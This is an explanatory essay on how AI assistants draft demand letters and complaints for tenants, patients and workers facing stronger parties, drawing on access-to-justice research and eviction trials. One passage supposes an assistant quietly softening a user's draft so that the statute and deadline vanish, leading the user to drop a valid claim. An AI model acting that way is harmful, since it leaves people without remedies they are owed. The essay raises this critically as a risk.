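# How AI assistants should help people assert legal rights against landlords, insurers, employers and hospitals

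## What choice does an assistant make when it drafts for the weaker party?

Many people now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with everyday legal problems, such as a landlord who keeps a deposit, an insurer that refuses a claim, an employer that underpays or a hospital bill that looks wrong. Often the person wants an email or a formal complaint, and the other side has more money and more experience with disputes. The assistant has to decide whether to write something that keeps the peace or something that states a legal right and makes a demand, and the user may not say which they want. This question belongs partly to the study of access to justice, meaning people's practical ability to get legal problems resolved lawfully, with or without a lawyer. It also draws on work about negotiation, legal ethics and the training of language models.

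### One deposit, three letters

In an invented dispute, a tenant in California paid a $2,000 security deposit. She moved out on 1 September, left the flat clean and took photographs. A California landlord has 21 days to return the whole deposit, or what remains of it with an itemised statement of deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The deadline passed on 22 September. It is now 1 October, and the landlord has sent neither money nor a statement. The tenant gives an AI assistant these facts and asks it to write to the landlord about the deposit.

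The assistant could write this:

> Hope you're well! I just wanted to check in about the deposit for the flat. No rush at all, but I'd be really grateful if you could look at it when you get a moment.

This is conciliatory drafting, which seeks agreement and protects the relationship but leaves legal entitlements unstated or in the background. Nothing in it is false, but the landlord would not learn from it that the tenant knows about the deadline, and "no rush" offers him more time than the law allows.

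Or it could write this:

> I moved out on 1 September and have received neither my $2,000 deposit nor a statement of deductions. California Civil Code section 1950.5 gave you 21 days to send them. Please send the full $2,000 to the address below by 15 October. If I have not received it by then, I intend to file a claim in small claims court.

Rights-assertive drafting means stating the facts, the legal entitlement, the remedy (what the writer wants done), a deadline and the next step, all in civil language. A demand letter states a claim and asks for a remedy by a set date, usually before any lawsuit.

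Or this:

> You are a thief and you picked the wrong tenant. Pay me $10,000 by tomorrow or I'll have you arrested and make sure you never rent out a flat in this town again.

Aggressive drafting accuses, insults, exaggerates the claim, or threatens more than the law or the writer's intentions support. Here both the tone and the sum are wrong. A California judge can award the deposit plus up to twice its amount if the landlord kept it in bad faith, so this tenant could win at most $6,000, and the missed deadline alone supports only $2,000 of that. The courts' guide lists a lawsuit as her remedy and doesn't mention arrest.

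Small claims court, the next step in the second letter, handles claims for modest sums under simple rules. The person who sues is the plaintiff and the other side is the defendant. In California an individual can claim up to $12,500 there, and California Courts' *Information for the Small Claims Plaintiff* (2024) explains that either side may ask a lawyer for advice beforehand but may not bring one to the hearing. Both sides are therefore self-represented litigants, people who conduct a court case without a lawyer (Americans also say "pro se"). The merit of a claim is how likely it is to succeed on the law and the provable facts. This tenant's claim looks strong if her account is complete, though the sum would change if she left owing a month's rent.

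### Firmness without hostility

A writer can change the tone, legal content or threatened next step of these letters without changing the other two, so a single scale from soft to hard describes them badly. The tenant could thank the landlord for two good years, then cite section 1950.5 and give a date. She could cite the law and propose a phone call instead of a lawsuit. She could call him a disgrace without mentioning the law, which would offend him and tell him nothing about her claim. "I'm so sorry to trouble you, but I'm afraid you now owe me $10,000" is politely worded but still aggressive, because the figure is inflated.

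A user who asks for a friendlier draft may want only the tone to change. An assistant that doesn't separate tone from legal content could remove the statute and the deadline along with the sharp words, and the user might not notice.

Legal-aid bodies and consumer agencies have long recommended assertive but civil letters. Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Return of Security Deposit in Small Claims Court* (2022) includes a template for almost exactly this dispute. The tenant fills in the dates and the sum, cites the 21-day rule, asks for the money within seven days, says they intend to sue and mentions the possible extra damages for bad faith. The letter ends, "I hope to hear from you promptly." Its form is still useful, but the guide's $10,000 small claims limit is out of date, and an assistant that copied it would pass on the error.

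Other advice agrees on most points. Alameda County Superior Court, also in California, tells plaintiffs that a demand should include the money or action they want, a brief summary, a deadline and their intent to sue. The People's Law Library of Maryland adds that a good demand letter is "polite and professional in tone". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law in the United States, tells customers whose first request is refused to be "calm, polite, and persistent". It recommends that letters set a deadline and say that the customer will report the problem to the state attorney general or consumer protection office if it isn't resolved by then.

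In an older post, the FTC warns against sending an "angry, sarcastic, or threatening letter", because the person who opens it probably did not cause the problem and may be able to fix it. This warning does not seem to cover truthfully saying what one will lawfully do next. In the FTC's own sample letter, the customer promises to wait until a given date before contacting a consumer protection agency.

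Courts treat a demand letter as part of settling. In California, a person must ask for the money before filing a small claims case, though California Courts' *Write a Demand Letter* makes an exception where there is a restraining order or where asking would be dangerous. Similarly, under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction* on conduct before a lawsuit in England and Wales, the claimant normally writes first with the basis of the claim, a summary of the facts, what they want and, if it is money, how they calculated it. The defendant then has 14 days to reply in a straightforward case. The stated aims include settling without a court case. The rules also discourage exaggeration, at least in extreme cases, because a person who knowingly makes a false statement in such a letter may face proceedings for contempt of court.

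All of this is advice and procedure from institutions that see many disputes, but it includes no measurement of whether an assertive letter gets more deposits back than a friendly one.

### What makes the other side more powerful

A party to a legal dispute can be weaker because it has less money, and so less access to lawyers. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter proposed that a party's strength also depends on how often it has the same kind of dispute. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a large landlord, has many similar disputes and plans for them. It has little at stake in each one and enough resources to think about the long run. A one-shotter rarely uses the legal system, and their claim is either too large for their means or too small to justify the cost of enforcing it. Most parties fall somewhere between the two.

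The first advantages of the repeat player on Galanter's list arise before any dispute. The repeat player writes the standard contract and, in his example, "requires the security deposit". It also keeps records from the start, has ready access to specialists, spends little to start each new case, and gets to know the court clerks. It has a reputation for fighting or settling, so its statements about what it will do are more believable than a stranger's. It can give up money in one case to win a rule that helps in later ones, and it can risk a large loss in some cases to do better across all of them.

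A made-up example shows how a company can profit from wrongly keeping deposits even when some tenants sue. Suppose it keeps $2,000 from each of 50 departing tenants, $100,000 in all, and five of them sue and win the maximum of $6,000 each. The company pays out $30,000 and is still $70,000 ahead. Leaving aside legal costs and reputation, it loses money only if more than a third of the tenants sue and win the maximum. When a tenant writes, the company has to judge whether she is one of the few who will sue, and the conciliatory letter above gives it no reason to think so. The tenant has only one deposit, so she can't offset its loss with gains from other cases.

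Power also comes from control over something the weaker party needs. Galanter cites earlier work on low-income renters which found that each tenant depends on one landlord, while the landlord depends only a little on each of many tenants. He sees a similar imbalance between employer and employee and between insurer and insured. A patient in the middle of treatment is plausibly in the same position with a hospital. This dependence lets the stronger party retaliate, which means harming someone for asserting a right, for example by dismissing an employee or refusing to renew a tenant's lease.

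The tenant in the deposit dispute has already left, so she faces much less danger of reprisal. Galanter notes that a one-shotter who expects no further dealings with the other side can fight without fearing reprisal. A tenant who sends an equally firm letter about mould while still living in the flat takes a greater risk, which bears on whether to send it at all.

Galanter called his essay speculative, and it supports an argument about structure with scattered data. Twenty-five years later, Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, judged it most significant as theory. They also noted that Galanter did not claim that the rich always win, though he is commonly misread that way. A one-shotter can borrow many of the repeat player's advantages from a lawyer or organisation that regularly handles similar cases. An AI assistant could plausibly provide some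 of these, such as knowledge of the statute, the usual form of the letter and a very cheap way to start. It has no obvious way to give the tenant a reputation for going to court or to spread the tenant's risk.

It can also be wrong to call the landlord the more powerful party. The *English Private Landlord Survey 2024* (2024), commissioned by the government's housing ministry (MHCLG), found that 45% of landlords in England own a single rental property. The median landlord had a gross income of £25,000 from sources other than rent, and 36% of individual landlords were retired. But single-property landlords account for only 21% of tenancies, while the 17% of landlords with five or more properties account for 49%. So tenants quite often face a larger landlord, even though the typical landlord is small. The survey covers only landlords who registered deposits themselves. Agents registered about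 70% of deposits, and larger landlords use agents more, so these figures may well understate larger landlords' share.

In the United States, building size is a rough guide to whether a landlord is an individual. *Who Owns America's Apartments?*, a research note from the apartment-industry body NMHC, draws on a 2024 federal survey in which individual investors owned 58.8% of rental homes in properties of two to four units and 4.6% in properties of fifty or more.

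If the landlord in the deposit dispute owns one flat and has never had a tenant leave before, he may be as much a one-shotter as she is, and he may not know the 21-day rule. She is owed the same money either way, but the likely reason for his silence is different, and perhaps so is the tone worth trying first. If the user says only "landlord", the assistant could ask which kind he is.

### What people ask chatbots to write

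The best direct evidence on how the public uses chatbots in disputes is a survey of 3,287 people in the UK, run between December 2025 and January 2026 by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. In JUSTICE's report on the survey, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 respondents reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Among those with a recent dispute, 26% of 18-to-24-year-olds had used one, against 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people with disputes, but were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%).

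The researchers also asked the 233 users to share their conversations, and 77 did. Help with drafting was among the most frequent requests. Some people asked for a template, or for a complaint, refund request or formal warning written from scratch. Others pasted in a complaint and asked the chatbot to make it "more impactful", while others wanted their text friendlier and less confrontational, so an assistant that always used the same tone would not suit everyone.

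Other messages didn't include what approach the writer wanted. One of the prompts in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), the press release for the study, resembles the invented tenant's problem: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" The part JUSTICE published doesn't show whether the writer wanted to compromise or contest the claim. Someone who writes this way leaves the choice to the assistant, unless the assistant asks.

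The survey sample came from Prolific, an online panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, so it probably underrepresents people who are rarely online. The 77 people who shared chats chose which ones to hand over and may have kept back the embarrassing or painful ones. JUSTICE does not report how many wanted firmer text and how many wanted softer, so the examples show that people make both requests but not in what proportion. Above all, the researchers did not assess the chatbots' replies. They also did not find out whether people acted on the replies or how the disputes ended, though follow-up interviews on such questions are due to begin.

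Evidence on purpose-built tools is also limited. For the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), Holli Sargeant of Cambridge University mapped 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or in development in British administrative, civil and family justice, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. According to Legal Futures, Sargeant's central finding was that evaluations of AI "have not yet measured the outcomes that matter most" to the people the justice system serves.

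## Why do people with good claims so often not press them?

The tenant with the missing deposit has noticed the loss, holds the landlord responsible, and is about to write to him. Research on everyday disputes suggests that most claims never get this far. An assistant usually deals with the people who remain, some of whom are still unsure whether to go on.

### From injury to claim

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) gives the standard account of how a harm becomes a dispute, in three stages called naming, blaming and claiming. People name a harm when they recognise that an experience has harmed them. They blame when they decide that somebody else is at fault and that something could be done about it. They claim when they tell that party and ask for a remedy. If the other side rejects the claim, even in part, it becomes a dispute. A delay counts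 as a rejection if the claimant takes it for resistance.

Their main example is the shipyard worker who installs asbestos insulation. For years these workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once workers saw it as a problem, and a worker had a grievance only once he held his employer or the manufacturer responsible.

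Tenants can lose their deposits in the same way. One believes that landlords always keep the deposit, so she never sees the loss as a harm. Another blames herself, thinking she must have left the oven dirty. A third complains to her sister but never writes to the landlord. Felstiner and his co-authors argued that most potential claims are dropped at these early stages, where no lawyer or court sees them. They cited little data for this and admitted that naming, or recognizing a harm, is very hard to measure, because asking people whether they have been harmed can make them notice that they have.

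Advisers also affect whether people press their claims. Felstiner and colleagues cite law professor Stewart Macaulay's study of lawyers who handled consumer complaints. The lawyers typically "cooled out" clients by persuading them that the grievance was not serious, had no remedy or wasn't worth the trouble, partly to avoid offending businesses that might become clients. Some divorce lawyers did the opposite and recommended litigation that would earn them a large fee.

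Even without any such motive, an AI assistant could lead a user to accept a loss just by softening a draft. The conciliatory letter about the deposit barely counts as a claim under this definition, because it neither blames the landlord nor asks him to pay.

According to the article, cheap legal help may also widen inequality. Small claims courts and fee waivers help people who have already named, blamed and claimed, so they may widen the gap if poverty or lack of education stops others earlier. An assistant that only drafts on request has the same limitation. But if somebody asks whether landlords normally keep deposits, an assistant that explains the 21-day rule is helping with naming.

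Hammerslev's later review, *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, covered 572 articles that use or cite the framework and found that people move back and forth between the steps. For example, a tenant may give up, then start again a month later because a friend tells her what the law says.

### How many people do nothing?

People usually do something about their legal problems, at least the ones that surveys pick up, but they typically act without help from anyone who knows the law. In a large survey of England and Wales, the Legal Services Board (2016), which oversees the regulation of lawyers there, found that people took no action on 13% of their legal issues. They sought formal advice on 35% and handled most issues alone or with help from family and friends.

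Many people with good claims don't think of their problem as a legal one. In the Ministry of Justice's *Legal Problem and Resolution Survey 2023*, half of the 10,324 adults surveyed in England and Wales had had at least one everyday problem in the previous 18 months that a court or tribunal might be able to resolve. Only 11% of people with a problem saw it as legal at the outset, according to Legal Futures' *Only 5% of people with legal problems seek advice from solicitor*. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar finding through surveys going back to the British scholar Hazel Genn in 1999: people never recognise a substantial share of such problems as legal, and seek professional advice for only a minority.

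The main American source is *The Justice Gap* (2022), a survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid. Low-income Americans sought legal help for 19% of their civil legal problems, and for 25% of those that affected them substantially. The rate was 22% for housing problems, 20% for employment, 14% for consumer issues and 13% for health care. These figures measure only contact with legal help, so someone who phoned the landlord repeatedly but never contacted a lawyer counts as not having sought it.

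Cost explains part of this. Among low-income people who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. But people with incomes at least four times the federal poverty level sought legal help for only 32% of their substantial problems, not much more often than low-income people did. Lack of knowledge seems to be a barrier at every income. For 74% of their problems, low-income respondents either thought a lawyer could not help or weren't sure, and better-off respondents gave similar answers. Low-income respondents also had little trust in the civil legal system, with only 28% agreeing that it treats people like them fairly.

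The Legal Services Corporation (LSC) says that the organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them. The American sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, whose argument Owens and colleagues summarise, objects to treating unmet legal need as a shortage of lawyers. She argues that the problem is that some people get a lawful resolution and others do not, and that hiring a lawyer is only one way to get one. A tenant could also get one by writing a good letter herself.

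Shame and fear also deter some people, though they are harder to count. *From Policy to Practice* (von Geldern, 2026), a dissertation on eviction in Washington State, draws partly on interviews with 23 tenants who had lost their cases before they reached legal help. They faced psychological strain as well as paperwork in the eviction process, and earlier research found that shame and stigma discouraged tenants from taking part in it. Some people also fear retaliation, which can be a sound reason not to press a claim.

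### Insurers and medical bills

The best data are on American health insurance, because regulators require some insurers to report them. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before treatment, in private plans within Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports what privately insured adults said in a 2025 survey. For *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills*, Duffy, Frasco and Trish (2024) surveyed 1,135 people, of whom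 203 had received a bill that their household disagreed with or could not afford.

| Source | What it counts | Share challenged | Result of the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 85 million denied in-network claims, HealthCare.gov plans, 2024 | Under 1% | Insurers reversed about a third |
| KFF | 4.1 million refusals of prior authorisation, Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | Insurers reversed 80.7%, at least in part |
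| Commonwealth Fund | Privately insured people who reported a denial for themselves or family in the past year | About half | Denied before care: 30% got the care, 25% a different kind. Denied after care: 33% owed less or nothing |
| Duffy and colleagues | Households with a disputed or unaffordable medical bill, 2023 | 61.5% | Where the matter was settled: 32.9% got a correction, 30.6% saw no change |

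The "under 1%" from HealthCare.gov and the "about half" from the survey don't contradict each other, because the first counts claims and the second counts people. An insurer may deny a claim because it is a duplicate or lacks a code, and the patient may never hear of it. Of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for in-network denials, 25% were administrative and only 5% were a lack of medical necessity. Insurers also paid some of the denied claims later, under a new claim. People who answer a survey presumably remember the denials that mattered to them. The 1% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often patients give up on something they wanted.

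Still, around half of the people who remembered a denial did not challenge it. Many told the Commonwealth Fund's interviewers that they thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had a right to one, or did not know whom to contact. Among insured adults who had received a bill for care they thought should be free or covered and had not challenged it, more than half were not sure they had the right to (Gupta 2024, *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers*). People know even less about the next stage, an appeal to an independent reviewer outside the insurer. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had this right and 51% were unsure. Federal rules limit outside review to denials based on medical necessity, so an assistant would be wrong to promise it to everyone.

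Pessimism was also the main reason people did not speak up about medical bills. In the survey by Duffy and colleagues, 86.1% of the 67 people whose household had not contacted the billing office thought doing so would not change the bill. About a third felt uncomfortable getting in touch, a quarter had no time, 8.7% worried it would harm their future care, and only 3.7% did not know how to do it.

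This pessimism looks mistaken for at least one kind of complaint, billing errors. Among the 37 people who thought the bill contained an error and got in touch, about 74% had it corrected. Callers more often wanted to ask about the price (56%) or the services (47%) than to negotiate (18%). A plain question may often be enough when the office has no reason to defend the mistake. The samples are small, and only 15% of the bills came from hospitals, with more from doctors' offices, so they are weak evidence of how a hospital responds when it believes its bill is right.

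### Why success rates don't carry over

Four out of five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, but people choose which refusals to appeal. They are more likely to bother when the treatment matters, the doctor is willing to help and the records support them. The insurer was probably right more often in the refusals that nobody appeals. An assistant therefore can't infer from the overall success rate that a particular user's appeal will probably succeed.

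At the 2024 rates, patients and doctors appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 93 of those appeals. If the other 885 had the same 81% success rate, roughly 714 more people would have given up a winning case, but a random sample of refusals, appealed or not, suggests the number may be much lower. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimates that 13% of refusals met Medicare's coverage rules. Reviewers for this federal watchdog examined 250 refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The estimate equals 130 in every 1,000 refusals. Even if nobody appealed any of those 130, they would make up only about 15% of the 885.

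The two sources cover different years, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, because insurers also reversed more than eight in ten appealed refusals in 2019. A better objection is that a patient can win an appeal by adding a document that was missing the first time, even if the insurer's refusal was reasonable on the file it had. So the share of winnable cases among the 885 may be higher than 15%, though probably well below 81%. The error rate is serious in any case, since 13% of 4.1 million refusals would be more than half a million errors a year.

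An appeal's chance of success also depends on what the insurer refused to cover. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, 63.9% of appeals about medical equipment and supplies succeeded in 2022, compared with 26.3% of appeals about ambulance transport. If an assistant quotes a success rate at all, it should use one for the user's kind of denial and warn that the rate covers only people who chose to appeal.

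Some people probably don't press good claims because of their education or personality, so silence doesn't necessarily mean a claim was weak. Duffy and colleagues estimated that a person without a high school diploma had a 20% chance of contacting the billing office about a problem bill, compared with over 60% for each of the more educated groups. The estimate for the least educated group is very imprecise. But extroverted people were also more likely to get in touch, and agreeable people less likely, and neither trait has much to do with whether a bill is correct.

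### Debts, evictions, wages and leases

Failing to respond does more harm when the stronger party sues. If a defendant does not respond or appear, the court can enter a default judgment, a win for the plaintiff regardless of the merits. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that, in the places with data, more than 70% of debt-collection suits over the previous decade ended in default judgment. Some of those defendants surely owed the money, but the judgments don't show how many had a defence, such as a wrong amount or a debt too old to enforce, because the defendants never raised one.

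Eviction courts have a similar problem. Earlier research cited by von Geldern found that in Pierce County, Washington, about a quarter of tenants sued for eviction lost because they had not filed an answer, and about 15% lost because they had missed a hearing. An assistant should therefore find out early whether the user has received court papers. If she has, emailing the landlord will not pause the court's deadlines.

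Workers with unpaid wages often never sue, so there is no record of their claims. Annette Bernhardt and colleagues surveyed 4,387 low-wage workers in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York for *Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (2009). Among those who had a serious problem at work and made no complaint, about half were afraid of losing their job and more than a third thought complaining would make no difference. The survey is old, but it is plausible that fear deters workers more than it deters patients with medical bills. Few patients feared that a call would harm their care, while an employee who complains still needs the next pay packet.

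The stronger party's paperwork can also persuade people that they have no claim. Galanter listed writing the standard contract as one of the repeat player's advantages, and some contracts contain terms that no court would enforce. In experiments reported in *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms* (2019), the legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin asked people to imagine a dispute with a landlord and varied what the lease said. When the lease contained an unenforceable term that put the cost on the tenant, participants were more likely to give up a valid claim and pay the cost themselves. They had no real deposit or home at stake, so the size of the effect in actual disputes is uncertain.

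Such a lease stops the tenant at the stage Felstiner and colleagues call blaming, because she concludes that the landlord was entitled to do what he did. She may well paste the clause into a chat and ask the assistant for a polite letter requesting an exception. If the clause is void, the assistant can help her most by telling her so before it writes anything.

### Does telling people their rights help?

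Washington has a statewide programme that provides lawyers for low-income tenants facing eviction, but in practice tenants usually have to attend a first hearing to be screened for it, and many don't attend. To test the effect of a short message in a randomised trial, Von Geldern and a local legal-aid organisation designed a postcard to tell tenants about the free help, urge them to go to the hearing and counter shame with the line "You deserve the chance to defend yourself in court", printed in capitals.

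The trial covered 712 hearings scheduled in Pierce County between January and May 2025. Households were chosen at random to receive the postcard. Tenants attended 60.3% of hearings in the postcard group and 52.0% in the comparison group, counting cancelled hearings as missed. That is about one extra tenant in court for every 12 postcards.

The effect weakened at each later step. More tenants were screened for a lawyer, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance, and the rise in appointed lawyers was weaker still. Eviction judgments and dismissals did not change significantly. The estimates all favoured tenants, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit, but there may equally have been none.

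Money judgments against tenants were 16.7% smaller in the postcard group, a difference of about $1,900. The difference was statistically significant, but it is based on the 235 cases where a court ordered the tenant to pay, and judgment size was one of several outcomes tested. The finding would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

In an earlier trial in Pima County, Arizona, mailing tenants self-help materials produced no meaningful rise in attendance. Legal aid was scarce there, and von Geldern suggests that tenants see little point in defending themselves without a lawyer. The two mailings also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether this explains the different results. But a chatbot that only explains the law is closer to the Arizona mailing, and it may do more good if it also tells the user which local organisation would take the case.

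### What follows for a default

Most of this evidence suggests that people ask for less than they are owed, often because they don't know they have a right or because they expect nothing to come of using it. An assistant that answers a vague request with a mild letter may make this worse. The user learns nothing about her rights from the letter, and if the landlord ignores it, she may take that as confirmation that complaining is useless. None of these studies tested letters, so this is an inference from the reasons people give up.

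People also have good reasons to drop a claim. Better-off Americans, who can more easily pay a lawyer, sought legal help for only 13% of their less serious problems, almost the same as the 14% that *The Justice Gap* reports for low-income people. Much of this reluctance to seek help is probably a sensible judgment that the matter wasn't worth the effort, so it would be odd to call all of it a failure of access to justice. Pressing a claim takes time. Among people who had challenged a denied claim and received a decision, more than 60% told the Commonwealth Fund that the insurer took a month or longer. A person may also have a weak case, or value the relationship more than the money.

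A tenant may let $2,000 go because she has never heard of the 21-day rule, or because she is moving abroad and wants no more to do with it. An assistant often can't tell which, but it can find out by stating the rule and the sum at stake in a sentence or two, then asking what she wants to do. If she still prefers the friendly note, the assistant should write her a good one.

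## Does firmer legal help get people better results?

The postcard in Pierce County brought more tenants to court but did not clearly change how their cases ended. The best evidence on whether more active help improves results comes from several randomized trials of help from a lawyer. Almost all concern eviction, where the tenant is defending a home and often owes rent. None compared lawyers told to be firm with lawyers told to be gentle, so any evidence about firmness comes from comparing one trial with another, which is weaker evidence.

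### A lawyer or no lawyer

Seron, Frankel and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, ran the first randomised trial of legal help for low-income tenants in New York City's Housing Court. Volunteer lawyers, mentored by legal-aid staff, represented some of the tenants. Of the tenants with a lawyer, 22% had a final judgment against them, compared with 51% of those without one. Tenants with lawyers were also much less likely to receive an eviction order, and much more likely to get an agreement requiring the landlord to reduce the rent or make repairs.

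The researchers describe these differences as independent of the merits of the cases. Because lawyers were assigned at random, both groups should have had a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so the lawyers can't have done better just by choosing stronger ones. This doesn't mean a lawyer helps a tenant with no defence as much as one with a good defence.

The New York lawyers apparently got better results without overwhelming landlords with filings. Cases with lawyers took longer to reach judgment but did not need significantly more court appearances. The programme may even have reduced the number of motions (formal requests for a ruling), especially after judgment.

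### Two courts in Massachusetts

A Harvard team ran two Massachusetts trials of full representation, in which a lawyer handles the whole case, and got very different results. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports one trial in full and compares its results with those of the other.

One randomised trial took place in a District Court, which hears many kinds of case. A legal-aid organisation wrote to tenants soon after their landlords had sued, and held clinics of two to three hours where its lawyers helped tenants fill in an answer (the written response to a lawsuit) and discovery forms (which ask the landlord for information and documents). Chance then decided which tenants were offered full representation. Of those who were not, 96% had no further legal help, although staff occasionally helped someone file a motion.

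The District Court trial compared having a lawyer for the whole case with getting brief help from one, because everyone in the comparison group had already been through the clinic and had a lawyer's help with the forms. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, is therefore misleading when it says that this group received no offer of limited help.

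The other trial covered 184 cases, and most of those that reached court went to a specialised Housing Court. A different legal-aid organisation gave everyone a shorter clinic or a meeting with a lawyer. It then offered full representation to 85 people and referred the other 99 to its "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the corridor and in mediation on the day of a hearing, but would not file motions or speak in court. Lawyers call this kind of help with part of a case limited or "unbundled" legal assistance. Lawyers spent an average of about 12.4 hours on each case in the full-representation group. The researchers estimate an average of 1.7 hours for the other group, which they think is too high.

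| | District Court: offer of full representation | District Court: clinic only | Housing Court: offer of full representation | Housing Court: lawyer for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the home | 66% | 38% | 33% | 34% |
| Average saving, in months of rent | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Motions before judgment, per tenant | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

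In the District Court, full representation made tenants much more likely to keep their homes and saved them much more money. Savings are the difference between what the landlord said was due and what the tenant ended up owing. The 9.4-month average is probably well above what a typical tenant saved, since the figures varied enormously and a few very large savings would pull it up.

In the Housing Court, more than ten extra hours of a lawyer's time per case made no detectable difference to any outcome. The trial was too small to detect modest effects. The researchers' models estimate that the effect on keeping the home was within nine percentage points of zero, and a cruder calculation from the raw percentages gives a range of about 14 points either way. But an effect as large as the 28 points found in the District Court looks unlikely.

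The lawyers also worked differently in the two courts. In the Housing Court they researched the law, met clients, asked for inspections and negotiated, but they aimed to settle and avoided causing difficulty for the landlord's lawyer or the judge. They seldom filed motions. They must also have advised many tenants at the clinics not to demand a jury, since tenants usually made that decision there. Jury trials were harder to schedule, so demanding one gave a tenant more time but could annoy the judge. The District Court lawyers filed about eight times as many motions before judgment, and their clients demanded juries more than four times as often.

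Greiner and colleagues call the District Court style "confrontational", meaning that lawyers used formal procedures to pressure the other side, such as motions to dismiss the case or to make the landlord answer questions. A lawyer can do this courteously. The style is closer to rights-assertive drafting than to aggressive drafting, so the trials are not evidence that insults or inflated claims help.

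The researchers think the contrast between the courts begins to suggest that "an assertive style of lawyering may pay dividends". They also cite a 1972 experiment in which Stapleton and Teitelbaum offered lawyers to young people in two juvenile courts. The offer reduced findings of delinquency from 56% to 40% in one court but had no visible effect in the other. Stapleton and Teitelbaum attributed the lack of effect to informal, judge-centred proceedings that discouraged lawyers from formally asserting their clients' rights.

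One could equally have predicted the opposite, because a lawyer who appears before the same judge every week may do better for clients by staying on good terms with that judge. Galanter's account of repeat players also suggests that a legal-aid lawyer might protect working relationships at the expense of a tenant who has only this case. Greiner and colleagues offer no evidence that the Housing Court lawyers did this.

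### Was it really the style?

Greiner and colleagues say they are speculating when they compare the courts, because the trials randomised which tenants got a lawyer but not which court or organisation they dealt with. The two trials also differed in several other ways that could explain the results.

The District Court lawyers put forward only tenants who they thought would lose without full representation and win with it. The Housing Court organisation did not screen its cases this way, and argued that this largely explained its result. The researchers doubted that explanation, because even an unscreened group should include some winnable cases and so show some benefit, yet the two Housing Court groups had almost identical results.

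This answer seems too quick. Suppose a lawyer could change the result in only one Housing Court case in five, and helped those tenants as much as the District Court lawyers helped their clients. The overall difference would be under six percentage points, which a trial of 184 cases would probably not detect.

Screening may also explain part of the difference in style. A lawyer with a good defence has more reason to file motions, so the District Court lawyers may have been confrontational partly because they had stronger cases.

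The courts were different too. In the Housing Court, almost everyone who saw the judge had first gone through mediation with a court employee called a housing specialist. These specialists investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If the parties still didn't agree, the judge pressed them to settle. Of the 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence. Lawyers may have had little room to change anything in such a system, whatever their style.

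The quality of the lawyer-for-the-day service probably doesn't explain why full representation seemed to add nothing. Only 56% of the tenants who could have used the service did so, and the group as a whole kept their homes slightly less often than the District Court tenants who had only been to a clinic. A better service for the comparison group also would not account for the main difference between the courts, which is that 66% of tenants offered full representation kept their homes in one and 33% in the other.

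Other differences between the courts could have helped or hurt the District Court tenants. Landlords had lawyers in 90% of District Court cases and roughly 60% of Housing Court cases, which should have made the District Court harder for tenants. More of the District Court tenants lived in public housing or had a federal rent subsidy. The subsidy gives landlords extra duties that a tenant's lawyer can enforce. But tenants can lose the subsidy if they lose the case, and housing lawyers told the researchers that this can make a tenant's threat to go to trial hard to believe.

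Selection and differences between the courts could plausibly explain most of the gap. An assertive style may well have helped, and there is no sign in either trial that it harmed tenants, but two courts are too few to separate the effect of style from the effects of other factors.

### Firm documents without a lawyer

The clinic-only group in the District Court matters more for AI assistants than the comparison of styles. These tenants' court filings looked quite assertive. Almost three-quarters demanded a jury, and they filed more than four times as many motions before judgment as the Housing Court tenants who were offered full representation. Yet only 38% kept their homes, and they saved about as much as tenants in the Housing Court.

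Greiner and colleagues point out that jury demands alone therefore can't explain why the fully represented tenants did so well. They suggest that the demand helped a lawyer who could apply pressure, perhaps because a landlord takes the threat of a trial more seriously when a lawyer makes it. The landlord's lawyer knows that an unrepresented tenant who asks for a jury has to prepare the case and present it themselves.

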